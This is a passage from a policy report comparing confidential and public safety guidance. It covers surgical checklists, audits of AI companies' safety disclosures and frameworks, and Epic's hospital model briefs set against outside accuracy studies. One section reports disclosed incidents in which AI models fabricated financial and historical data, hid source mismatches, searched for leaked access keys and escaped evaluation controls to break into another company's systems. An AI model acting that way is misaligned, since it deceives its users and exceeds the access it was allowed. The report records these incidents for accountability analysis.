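Regulators do not inspect sites at random, so some of these differences may have other causes. The study also measured scrutiny by officials who can enter a plant and demand documents. Journalists and local residents can do neither, so their attention might have a weaker effect. For AI guidance, this suggests that a confidential code could work if a regulator regularly checked how deployers used it. Few of the arrangements described earlier include such checks. California's confidential filings, for example, cover risks inside the developer but not what happens at a hospital.

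### Surgical checklists

Checklists are much more specific than industry codes, so it should be easier to tell whether people follow them. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms who the patient is and where to cut, asks whether the patient has had antibiotics, and counts the sponges at the end. The checklist is public, so secrecy did not affect how well it worked.

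Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania and the United States. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before its introduction with 3,955 who had surgery after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other changes at these hospitals may have contributed. The hospitals had also agreed to take part, and researchers collected data there while a local team trained the staff.

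Ontario then tried surgical checklists on a much larger scale. From July 2010, its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they completed one, and the hospitals reported rates close to 100%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist.

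| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hospital study: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight-hospital study: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The hospitals started with fewer deaths, so they had less room to improve, and three months may be too short for staff to learn a new routine. The earlier study may also have overestimated the benefit. Another possibility is that many teams filled in the form without doing the checks on it.

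#### What self-reported completion hides

A completed form records that somebody ticked the boxes, but not whether the surgeon stopped to listen, whether anyone felt able to object, or whether a nurse filled it in after the operation. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed 100% completion of the checks before incision. None of the teams carried out every check, and on average they did about four of the 13.

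A rough calculation suggests that something similar could have happened in Ontario. Complications fell by 36% in the eight-hospital study, while the Ontario results are consistent with a fall of at most about 10%. If the checklist was as effective in Ontario whenever a team really used it, it changed what happened in at most about 28% of operations (10 ÷ 36), even though hospitals were reporting almost full compliance. The teams in the other 72% were not necessarily careless, since some would already have been doing the checks.

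Other studies provide better evidence that the checklist can work. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) reports a trial that introduced it in random order across five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that helped their teams adopt a checklist. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% in three years, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose slightly. Because the 14 hospitals had volunteered and completed the programme, they were probably more committed than most.

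In Ontario, the public could see every hospital's compliance rate, but the hospitals produced the rates themselves and almost all of them looked perfect, so nobody could use them to tell a careful hospital from a careless one. In Wisconsin, outside analysts produced the published ratings, which showed clear differences between hospitals.

The same thing could easily happen with AI guidance. If the overnight-risk tool prompts nurses to click "I have reviewed the limitations" at the start of each shift, the hospital could truthfully publish a 99% completion rate while dialysis patients go six hours without a check. The times when nurses saw those patients would be much more informative, and the hospital's records probably already contain them.

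### Reading a code of ethics

Unlike checklists, which list particular actions, codes of ethics often state only general principles, and people may read them without changing what they do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a large professional society for computer scientists, and its code is public.

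All participants decided what to do in 11 short scenarios involving ethical problems at work. The researchers told one group, but not the control group, to consider the ACM's code while deciding. They found no effect on the decisions.

This experiment comes closer than the other studies to isolating the effect of access to the text, because neither group faced an audit or a penalty. It suggests that showing people a general code is not enough. However, a sample of 168 could have missed a small effect, and people may answer scenarios differently from how they act when they have a deadline and a manager.

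The result may also not apply to guidance that contains facts the reader lacks. Most developers already know that they should be honest and avoid harm, so they learn little from the code. But a nurse who reads that a score underestimates the risk for dialysis patients learns something she could not have worked out herself. Publishing that kind of warning is more likely to help than publishing a statement of values.

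### Codes for AI

The number of AI codes grew quickly in the late 2010s. Gutierrez and Marchant (2021), in *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, searched for programmes published between 2001 and 2019 and found 634 from governments, companies and non-profits, most of them from the last few years of that period. Only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

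The survey predates ChatGPT, the AI companies' 2023 White House commitments and the EU's Code of Practice, but it still helps separate secrecy from weak enforcement. Gutierrez and Marchant could count only programmes they could find, so all the codes were public, yet about 70% had no visible means of enforcement. Publishing a code evidently does not lead its authors to add enforcement. The survey cannot show whether confidential codes are enforced better or worse, and some public codes may have had undisclosed enforcement arrangements.

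More recent work looks at fewer programmes in more depth. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI, using Bovens's definition to assess accountability. The American system for approving medical devices that use AI gets the top rating for accountability. The Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a public database of adverse events, and can recall a product. Sentencing software used by American courts gets a lower rating, partly because trade secrecy prevents defendants from examining it and partly because no agency has to investigate its errors.

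Openness and enforcement occur together in both cases, so the ratings cannot show which matters more. The ratings are also one person's judgements. Rost notes that the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies combine the weakest institutions in the sample with some of the most capable systems, and that six cases are too few to tell which of the two causes the problems.

### Codes that outsiders enforce in private

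None of these studies compared a confidential code with a public one that had the same audits and penalties. The closest cases are codes with outside audits whose results the public does not see. Club theory, discussed earlier, predicts that these could do better than public codes without audits.

The evidence for this prediction is mixed. *Covenants with weak swords* found that sites certified to the environmental standard ISO 14001, whose outside audits need not be published, reduced their emissions more than other sites. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues cite another study that reached the same conclusion by a different method, and one that found no link between certification and lower emissions. Responsible Care's certification, which was modelled on ISO 14001, had no measurable benefit. Sites choose to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas Responsible Care imposed its audits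 on every member, including those with little interest in improving.

Chemical distributors, which buy from manufacturers and resell to other businesses, have gone further than either. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors' safety practices, and distributors grew tired of facing a different audit from each supplier. Their association launched its own code in 1991 and voted in 1998 to require on-site audits by an outside firm. Nash reports that the association expelled three companies that refused an earlier review of their policies and nine that refused the on-site audit. By April 2000 the auditors had visited more than 120 companies and told three to fix their systems and be audited again.

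Almost all of this happened out of public view. The association would not name the companies it expelled, and each distributor owned its audit report and usually kept it private. Nash found no studies of whether the code reduced accidents or pollution, so its strictness does not prove that it worked. Its enforcement was still much stronger than Responsible Care's at the time, even though it depended less on public opinion.

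The pressure came from customers and suppliers. A group of 18 manufacturers paid for additional inspections of distributors that handled especially hazardous chemicals. These inspections covered what workers did, such as how they unloaded a truck, and whether the distributor had written procedures. A manufacturer could read the report before signing a contract and choose another distributor if it disliked the findings.

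Hospitals could do something similar with AI developers. A group of large hospitals could pay for independent tests of a predictive tool, share the results among themselves and refuse to buy tools whose guidance turned out to be wrong. They could do all this without publishing anything. This would protect patients as long as their interests matched the hospital's. The two might differ if, for instance, following the guidance required more nurses at night. A patient would then be like a family living next to a distributor's warehouse, who could not see the inspection report and had no contract to cancel.

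## Audits of what AI companies publish about safety

People who cannot read a company's private safety guidance can still study what it publishes. Several groups of researchers have done this by writing a list of criteria, searching each company's public documents for evidence on every item, and awarding points for what they find. A company usually gets no points for anything it keeps private, so a low score can mean that the company lacks certain safety practices or only that it has not disclosed them.

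### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

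The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3% and Apple came last with 13.3%. This does not mean that the companies broke half their promises, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. Silence is a clear breach only there, and the average on that commitment was 64%. The detailed scores show which facts companies were willing to publish about their main model:

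| Published information | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Effects on societal risks, such as bias | 7 |
| Results of safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Most companies published something on uses and limitations, the items closest to guidance for deployers. Amazon, for example, warned that its Nova models were not designed to give medical advice. Far fewer published the test results a hospital would need to judge whether such a warning is adequate.

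This pattern fits the prediction that companies will publish favourable facts and omit others if buyers don't notice what is missing. Capabilities help sell a model, and a list of prohibited uses helps shift blame onto customers who ignore it. But some of the zeros are due to strict criteria. Microsoft and Nvidia had published safety results but got no credit because the results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

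#### Scoring the promise to secure model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies promised to keep their unreleased weights in a secure environment, limit access to staff who need it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. Wang and colleagues made each promise an indicator and gave no credit for general statements about cybersecurity.

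Anthropic got two points out of three. It had described security measures for its model weights, including controls that require two people to act together, and its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme. It missed the third point because it described its access controls without saying that they covered the weights. OpenAI also got two points, for secure research environments and a system that restricts access to weights, but had published nothing on insiders. Meta got none. It had said it intended to detect insider threats, but gave no evidence that it was doing so.

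Meta's zero is hard to interpret because Meta had released the weights of the model in question, Llama 3.3, for anyone to download, so the commitment could only have mattered before the release. In the detailed scores, Palantir received full marks because it does not appear to develop frontier models. But the study's headline figures for this commitment, an average of 17% and 11 companies with zero, count Palantir as a zero. With full marks for Palantir, the average is 23% and 10 companies have zero.

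Companies scored highest on watermarking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but much of that score came from similar default points. Half the companies got full marks because their main models did not produce audio or images. Without all these default points, the overall average would be about 50%.

#### Whether secrecy about security is justified

Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could undermine it. But they point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests the others could disclose more without harming themselves.

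AI companies have a strong case for keeping secret the details of a security measure that would help an attacker, but a weak case for hiding that the measure exists. A spy who wants to steal weights from a leading AI company will already assume that it watches for insider threats, so confirming this gives little away. A list of the behaviours that trigger an alert would be much more useful to the spy.

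However, a company's confirmation that it has a programme proves little. Outsiders cannot check this, and a token programme gets the same point as an excellent one. Only someone with inside access, such as an embedded assessor, could tell them apart.

The scoring also gives credit for private exchanges whose content outsiders cannot see. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership by itself earned a company two of the 30 points, one for sharing non-public information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares sensitive information about risks. It therefore accounts for up to 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap. Company size may explain much of the rest, since larger companies have more staff to write documents.

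### Safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines one type of document in much more depth. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and the study covers 12 that did. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more credit to statements worded as "we will" than to those worded as "we may consider".

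Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, which other industries took decades to reach. But a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20%, and the best existing answers would earn 75%.

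Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Internal auditors are employees who independently check other teams' work. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, because it wrote that its framework was subject to independent internal audit. It did not say whether the auditors examine AI risks themselves or only check that staff followed the procedure. Large companies usually have internal auditors for their accounts, so a zero may mean that these auditors never look at AI risk, or that the framework's writers did not think to mention them.

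The researchers acknowledge this problem. They scored only the frameworks, so a company with strong practices and a thin document could do worse than one with weak practices and a detailed document. The choice of documents also affects the ranking. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, with 21% to 20%, while a rating by AI Lab Watch that drew on more kinds of evidence gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. And the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, to write the framework that came third, as they disclose. (Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, so its score is out of date.)

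These scores make secrecy about security look even less necessary. Amazon got the highest mark for measures against theft, 74%, after writing nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. xAI scored zero after writing only that it had appropriate standards in place. Amazon has a commercial reason to describe its security because it sells cloud computing, but it evidently did not think that naming a well-known encryption standard would help a thief.

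#### Internal iteration or external accountability

Stelling and colleagues argue that the frameworks are more useful to companies developing their own risk management than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. In Bovens's terms, a forum can pass judgement only if it can tell whether the company did what it said. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". It is hard to imagine conduct that would clearly break this rule. None of the 12 companies set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Many promised to develop safeguards later without specifying them, and some allowed themselves to relax their standards if competitors took greater risks.

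This vagueness is defensible because nobody knows exactly which safeguards will work on a model with abilities that no model has yet, and a company that commits too early may commit to the wrong ones. A flexible framework can still help staff agree on who decides what, but it should not count as much of a constraint just because it is public.

Legal penalties could make the problem worse. Under SB 53, California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove commitments specific enough to be broken. The researchers found that companies had weakened some commitments between versions without explaining why. Legal penalties or competition could have caused this. Without a record of the reasons for each change, outsiders cannot tell whether the change was justified.

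Publication did allow outsiders to catch xAI in an inconsistency. Its draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and its model Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, released in August 2025, no longer contained the thresholds, which outsiders could notice only because the draft was public. xAI had also committed to sharing its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

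### Two transparency indices

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 indicators to measure how much 13 developers of large general-purpose models disclose. The index is meant to measure disclosure, so a zero means a lack of disclosure, which avoids part of the problem of interpreting silence. The average score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14.

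The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports instead of relying on public information. In response, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Many of the earlier gaps therefore concerned information that companies had and were willing to publish when asked. This supports the prediction that companies disclose more when someone keeps a public list of what is missing.

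The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers had rewritten the indicators and added companies such as xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but the company did not submit a report that year, and companies that prepare their own reports score higher. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 and left them out in 2025.

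Only three of the 100 indicators directly concern guidance for deployers. They cover documentation for responsible use, safeguards for outside developers, and safeguards for business customers. A few others, such as a log of changes to the model and reports of security incidents, would help a deployer. A developer could publish excellent instructions for hospitals and still get a low total score because it discloses nothing about its training data.

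The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, as one would expect if business customers ask harder questions than consumers do. But an index of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, found nearly the opposite.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They looked for answers to eight questions about safety and evaluation for each agent, and could not find 135 of the 240 answers. The share missing was 66% for agents sold to businesses, 60% for agents that operate a web browser, and 44% for agents in chat applications.

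One possible reason for the contrast is that many business products run on another company's model, and their vendors may have done little safety testing of their own. Another is that vendors keep their documentation behind a customer login, as Epic does. The researchers who compiled the index cannot distinguish between these explanations because they relied mostly on public sources, though they made accounts and tried demonstrations where they could.

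The gap matters most for products that let businesses build their own agents, because the vendors often leave the safeguards to the customer. With HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a business decides which actions need a person's approval, and an agent that starts automatically can run without approval. The business cannot inspect the underlying model, so it depends heavily on the vendor's instructions and test results. HubSpot said an outside firm had tested the product's security, but did not publish the methods or results.

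Staufer and colleagues treated missing information more carefully than most. They wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. They also gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A company that has seen a list of its own gaps and does not respond gives slightly more reason for suspicion than one that nobody asked, though it may still have a good answer but no employee responsible for sending it.

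The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found ample information on what agents could do and little on their safety. The imbalance persists in the newer edition, where nine of the 30 agents had published results from tests of ability and 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. The researchers changed their criteria for including agents, so the two editions do not show whether disclosure has improved.

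### OpenAI's disclosure of six incidents

Companies also decide which of their failures to publish. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of misbehaviour by its models (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). One model that could not obtain some earnings data searched public code for leaked access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and then made up the figures. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models invented missing historical data and hid mismatches between sources. Incident reports like these can also warn deployers, for example a bank that uses such a model for research.

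OpenAI published unflattering details of six incidents even though no industry-wide standard set out what it had to disclose, which counts against the idea that companies publish only good news. However, it had recently disclosed a worse incident, in which models under evaluation escaped their intended controls and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The six smaller incidents may have done little further damage to its reputation, and reporting them may have helped restore trust.

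The earliest of the six had happened the previous October, almost a year before. OpenAI has since set deadlines of six business days for disclosing simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases will take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay the details. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. An employee who thinks the reviewers have wrongly held back a case can appeal to senior leadership, but nobody outside the company has a say in the process.

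Outsiders cannot tell how representative the six incidents are. They may be everything OpenAI found or a small selection. The number also depends on how hard the company looked. Suppose two companies each have 60 incidents a year and disclose every one they detect. The first detects half and discloses 30, while the second detects a tenth and discloses six. The second appears five times safer because it monitors its models less.

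A company could reduce this problem by publishing how much of its models' activity it monitors, how many cases employees flag, and how many of those the reviewers reject. These totals would help an attacker very little. Without them, a ranking of companies by the number of incidents they disclose would mostly give the worst scores to the companies that search hardest for incidents and disclose the most.

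### Inferring practice from published documents

A company's silence about a practice is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice when companies that have it usually say so. To use internal audit as an example again, with invented numbers, suppose that 50 out of 100 companies have internal auditors who examine AI risk, and that the other 50 never claim to. If 90% of the companies with auditors mention them in public, 55 companies stay silent and only five of those have auditors. An outsider who assumes that a silent company has none will be right 91% of the time. If only 40% mention them, 80 companies stay silent and 30 of those have auditors, so the same assumption will be wrong more than a third of the time.

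A company can mention its auditors in one sentence without risking security, so silence about them is fairly good evidence that they don't exist or don't cover AI. Silence about insider threats is weaker evidence, because some companies will be cautious about discussing them. Silence about customer documentation is weaker still. For example, Epic's model briefs are detailed, but a researcher who searched only public sources might conclude that they didn't exist. Before concluding the same about another vendor, the researcher should ask one of its customers.

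Statements are easier to use than silence. Outsiders can establish what a company has promised, compare it with what competitors have promised, and notice when a promise disappears. They can also catch a company that fails to publish something it said it would. They cannot tell from the documents whether staff carry out a promise that leaves no public trace, such as an internal review before a release. Outside evaluators could check such a review, but all 12 frameworks scored zero on a commitment to let them report without interference. (Anthropic's later agreement with METR rules out a veto.)

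Published material also does little to show whether its claims are accurate. A developer can publish a list of its model's limitations and get them wrong, and neither a high transparency score nor a careful reading of the list would reveal the error. Someone has to compare the claims with what happens when people use the system, as hospitals can with their own records.

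## Hospital AI: vendor documentation compared with outside measurements

Epic's model briefs state how accurate its models were in Epic's own tests, and researchers at hospitals that use the models have published their own results. Most of the models did worse in these hospitals than Epic had reported. One of the largest shortfalls was in Epic's original model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But another widely used model performed almost exactly as stated, even though its brief was just as confidential.

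### Who can obtain a model brief

Only people with a customer's login can read the briefs. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) marks them in its references as requiring institutional access.

Outsiders usually learn what the briefs contain from published descriptions by researchers at customer hospitals. But when Lu and colleagues scored a set of briefs, they withheld the passages they based their scores on to respect copyright, so readers cannot check the scores against the text. Even researchers with access sometimes rely on conversations rather than documents. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees for Epic's own accuracy figures on its newer sepsis model.

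Publishing the briefs would let outsiders read Epic's claims but not test them. To test a model, researchers need its scores for real patients and records of those patients' outcomes, both of which hospitals that run the model have.

### What the briefs left out

Lu and colleagues merged 15 published guidelines on documenting medical prediction models into a list of 220 items. In March 2021 they collected the briefs for 12 of Epic's most widely used models, and four reviewers checked every brief against the list. The median brief covered 39% of the items that applied to it, and the most complete covered 47%.

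No developer could reasonably report all 220 items, 77 of which appeared in only one guideline, so these low totals are not damning. Lu and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the overall rate. The specific items that were missing are more informative.

| Item | Briefs reporting it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| How staff should use the model in clinical care | 12 |
| How the developer handled missing data | 6 |
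| External validation | 4 |
| Accuracy for separate groups of patients | 4 |
| How to fit the model into clinical work | 4 |
| Specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly leaves unflagged) | 1 |
| Margin of error for the accuracy figures | 0 |
| Plot comparing predicted with actual risk | 0 |

A hospital could learn from these briefs what a model was for and how well it had done on Epic's data, but usually not whether it worked elsewhere or equally well for men and women. At most one brief warned users when to stop using the model. The reviewers were also lenient. On the item about how the developer had tested the model in a new setting before deployment, they could credit a brief for telling the hospital to contact a support representative.

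Publicly documented models were not necessarily better tested. Lu and colleagues cite a review of 164 models from the scientific literature, of which only 12% had external validation, compared with a third of Epic's briefs. The comparison is rough because the two reviews used different criteria and many models in journals never reach a hospital. Still, publishing the 164 models in journals had not led most researchers to test them on outside data.

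Lu and colleagues discussed their paper with Epic's data science team after posting a preliminary version. Epic then updated briefs with margins of error, its methods for handling missing data, and more detail on its algorithms. It also pointed out two grading mistakes. The updates Lu and colleagues list do not include external validation or results for separate groups of patients. Epic could calculate a margin of error from data it already had, but testing a model at more hospitals requires a new study.

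Customers could always see these gaps, and some may have complained privately. The changes came after people with private access published their criticism, though the briefs stayed confidential.

### Stated and measured accuracy

Patel and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2018 and August 2025 that tested Epic's models on a hospital's own patients. They found 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, and combined the results for each model that had at least two studies.

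| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Combined AUROC in outside studies | Lowest and highest outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (original model) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

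Chance alone gives 0.5, so only the amount above 0.5 is useful. In outside measurements, the original sepsis model's margin over chance was only about half what the vendor stated, while the deterioration model's was nearly as large as stated.

The readmission model's shortfall is small. Patel and colleagues report that Epic's margin of error does not overlap with theirs for three models, including this one, but after rounding both margins include 0.73. One hospital in North Carolina got 0.76, better than Epic's own figure. The lowest result, 0.51, came from a study of only 467 patients, all receiving antibiotics by injection or drip outside hospital.

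The end-of-life model's shortfall is probably smaller than it looks. It is easy to rank a frail 90-year-old above a healthy 30-year-old, but harder to rank patients who are all seriously ill. Two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients, and their results were 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over, and its result was 0.82. That is still below Epic's 0.89, so the focus on cancer patients probably explains only part of the gap.

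Epic also wrote the brief for the deterioration model and kept it behind the same login, but the figure in it was accurate on average. Confidential briefs therefore do not always contain inflated claims. However, an average is of limited use to a particular hospital, and a brief that gives only one figure, even an accurate one, will mislead some readers. A study of seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system found AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.85 for this model. For every model in the table, more than nine-tenths of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies, not chance.

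Patel and colleagues note that hospitals with disappointing results may have been less likely to publish them, which would make the combined figures too high. The figures could also be too low, because a study showing that a famous company's model fails makes a more interesting paper than one showing that it works as described. The evidence is also fairly concentrated, with five of the 22 studies using patients at the University of Michigan.

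### What the sepsis shortfall meant for patients

Doctors want to catch sepsis early because each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published a test of Epic's original sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 6.6% of which involved sepsis. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and did not flag 83% of those without it.

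In 1,000 admissions, 66 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them (33%) and miss 44. It would also wrongly flag 159 (17%) of the 934 patients without sepsis.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to check 181 patients to find 22 with sepsis, or about eight for each one. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the model would miss more cases. (A case that the model missed was not necessarily one that the doctors missed, because they could recognise sepsis without it.)

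A hospital would have expected better from Epic's stated AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. An AUROC does not determine how many cases a model catches, but we can estimate this roughly by assuming that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, a model with the AUROC of 0.63 that the Michigan study measured would catch 21 of the 66 patients at this rate of false alarms, close to the actual 22. A model in Epic's stated range would catch 34 to 43, so the shortfall is roughly 12 to 21 additional missed cases per 1,000 admissions.

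### The newer sepsis model

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data, which they could not do with the original. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so this time Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were about right or even low.

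The original model, running silently on the same patients, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The lowest matches the combined figure in the table above. The others are higher probably because this study also counted people who came to the emergency department and went home. Few of them have sepsis, and a model can easily give them low scores. When Dutta and colleagues tested the newer model at Mass General Brigham, in and around Boston, its AUROC was 0.89 across all visits but only 0.75 for patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital.

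Both numbers are correct, and a developer could truthfully put either in a brief. If Epic's test of its original model had included emergency patients who went home, part of that model's apparent shortfall would come from measuring different patients. A reader can judge a stated AUROC only if the document also makes clear which patients the figure covers.

The newer model still produces many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis, depending on the health system.

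The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied widely. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients.

According to Epic's guidance, the score is also unreliable in the first hour after a patient arrives unless blood count results are available. Following Epic's recommendation, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught only about 42% of the total. A nurse who does not know about this limit could be wrongly reassured by a low score.

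In response to the meta-analysis, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that the studies mostly covered first-generation models, that the four-system study had validated the current sepsis model, and that Epic already advises customers to test and adapt models locally. This is a reasonable defence of the newer model, but all four health systems had first retrained it on their own patients, so their results do not show how it performs without retraining. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

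### How much secrecy explains

Models often lose accuracy in new hospitals, whether or not their documentation is public. Patel and colleagues suggest several reasons: a model may have learned quirks of its training data, the new hospital may have different patients, or medical practice may have changed since training. They add that these problems are not unique to any one vendor.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the original sepsis model did poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who suspects sepsis will usually order antibiotics, which raises the patient's score. The model then appears to predict sepsis that the doctor already suspects. Publishing a full description of the model might have helped outside experts spot this flaw without seeing any patient data, although experts at customer hospitals had the same opportunity.

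Deployers eventually found the shortfall by comparing the model's scores with their own records, without needing a public brief. Epic released the model in 2018 and hundreds of hospitals adopted it, but the Michigan study did not appear until 2021. Few hospitals checked the claims, and the meta-analysis found only three studies of the model, covering 11 groups of patients. Wong and colleagues write that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them first.

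Hospitals were also slow to act on the results. Many were still running the original model four years after the Michigan study, even though they could read the study, the brief and the description of the model's replacement. Epic recommends retraining the newer model on at least 35,000 visits, and some hospitals may have lacked the data or staff to do this, a problem that publishing the brief would not have solved.

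Public measurements may have had more influence on Epic. Epic released the newer model the year after the Michigan study and addressed some of the criticisms, though it may have been working on the model already. Outside tests then supported the model's stated accuracy, while its brief remained behind the login. So the gap between stated and measured accuracy can close without public documentation, at least when hospitals retrain the model and some publish their results.

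A public brief would still help people outside the hospital. A patient can read in a journal that the original model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan, but she has no way to see what Epic told her own hospital about setting the threshold or to find out whether the hospital followed that advice.

### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

The US government briefly required developers to show information like this to the staff who used their tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for health-records software, adopted the rule in late 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

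From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. These included who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, its training data, and how well it worked. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, an association of health technology professionals.

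The rule had two limits. "Users" meant people working in hospitals and clinics, so patients and journalists gained no access. Developers had to report external validation only when it was available, so a developer that had never tested its tool elsewhere could leave this out. External validation was one of the main gaps Lu and colleagues had found.

ONC at first encouraged clinicians to ask for the information. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) suggested that they tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" About a year after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed abolishing it. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

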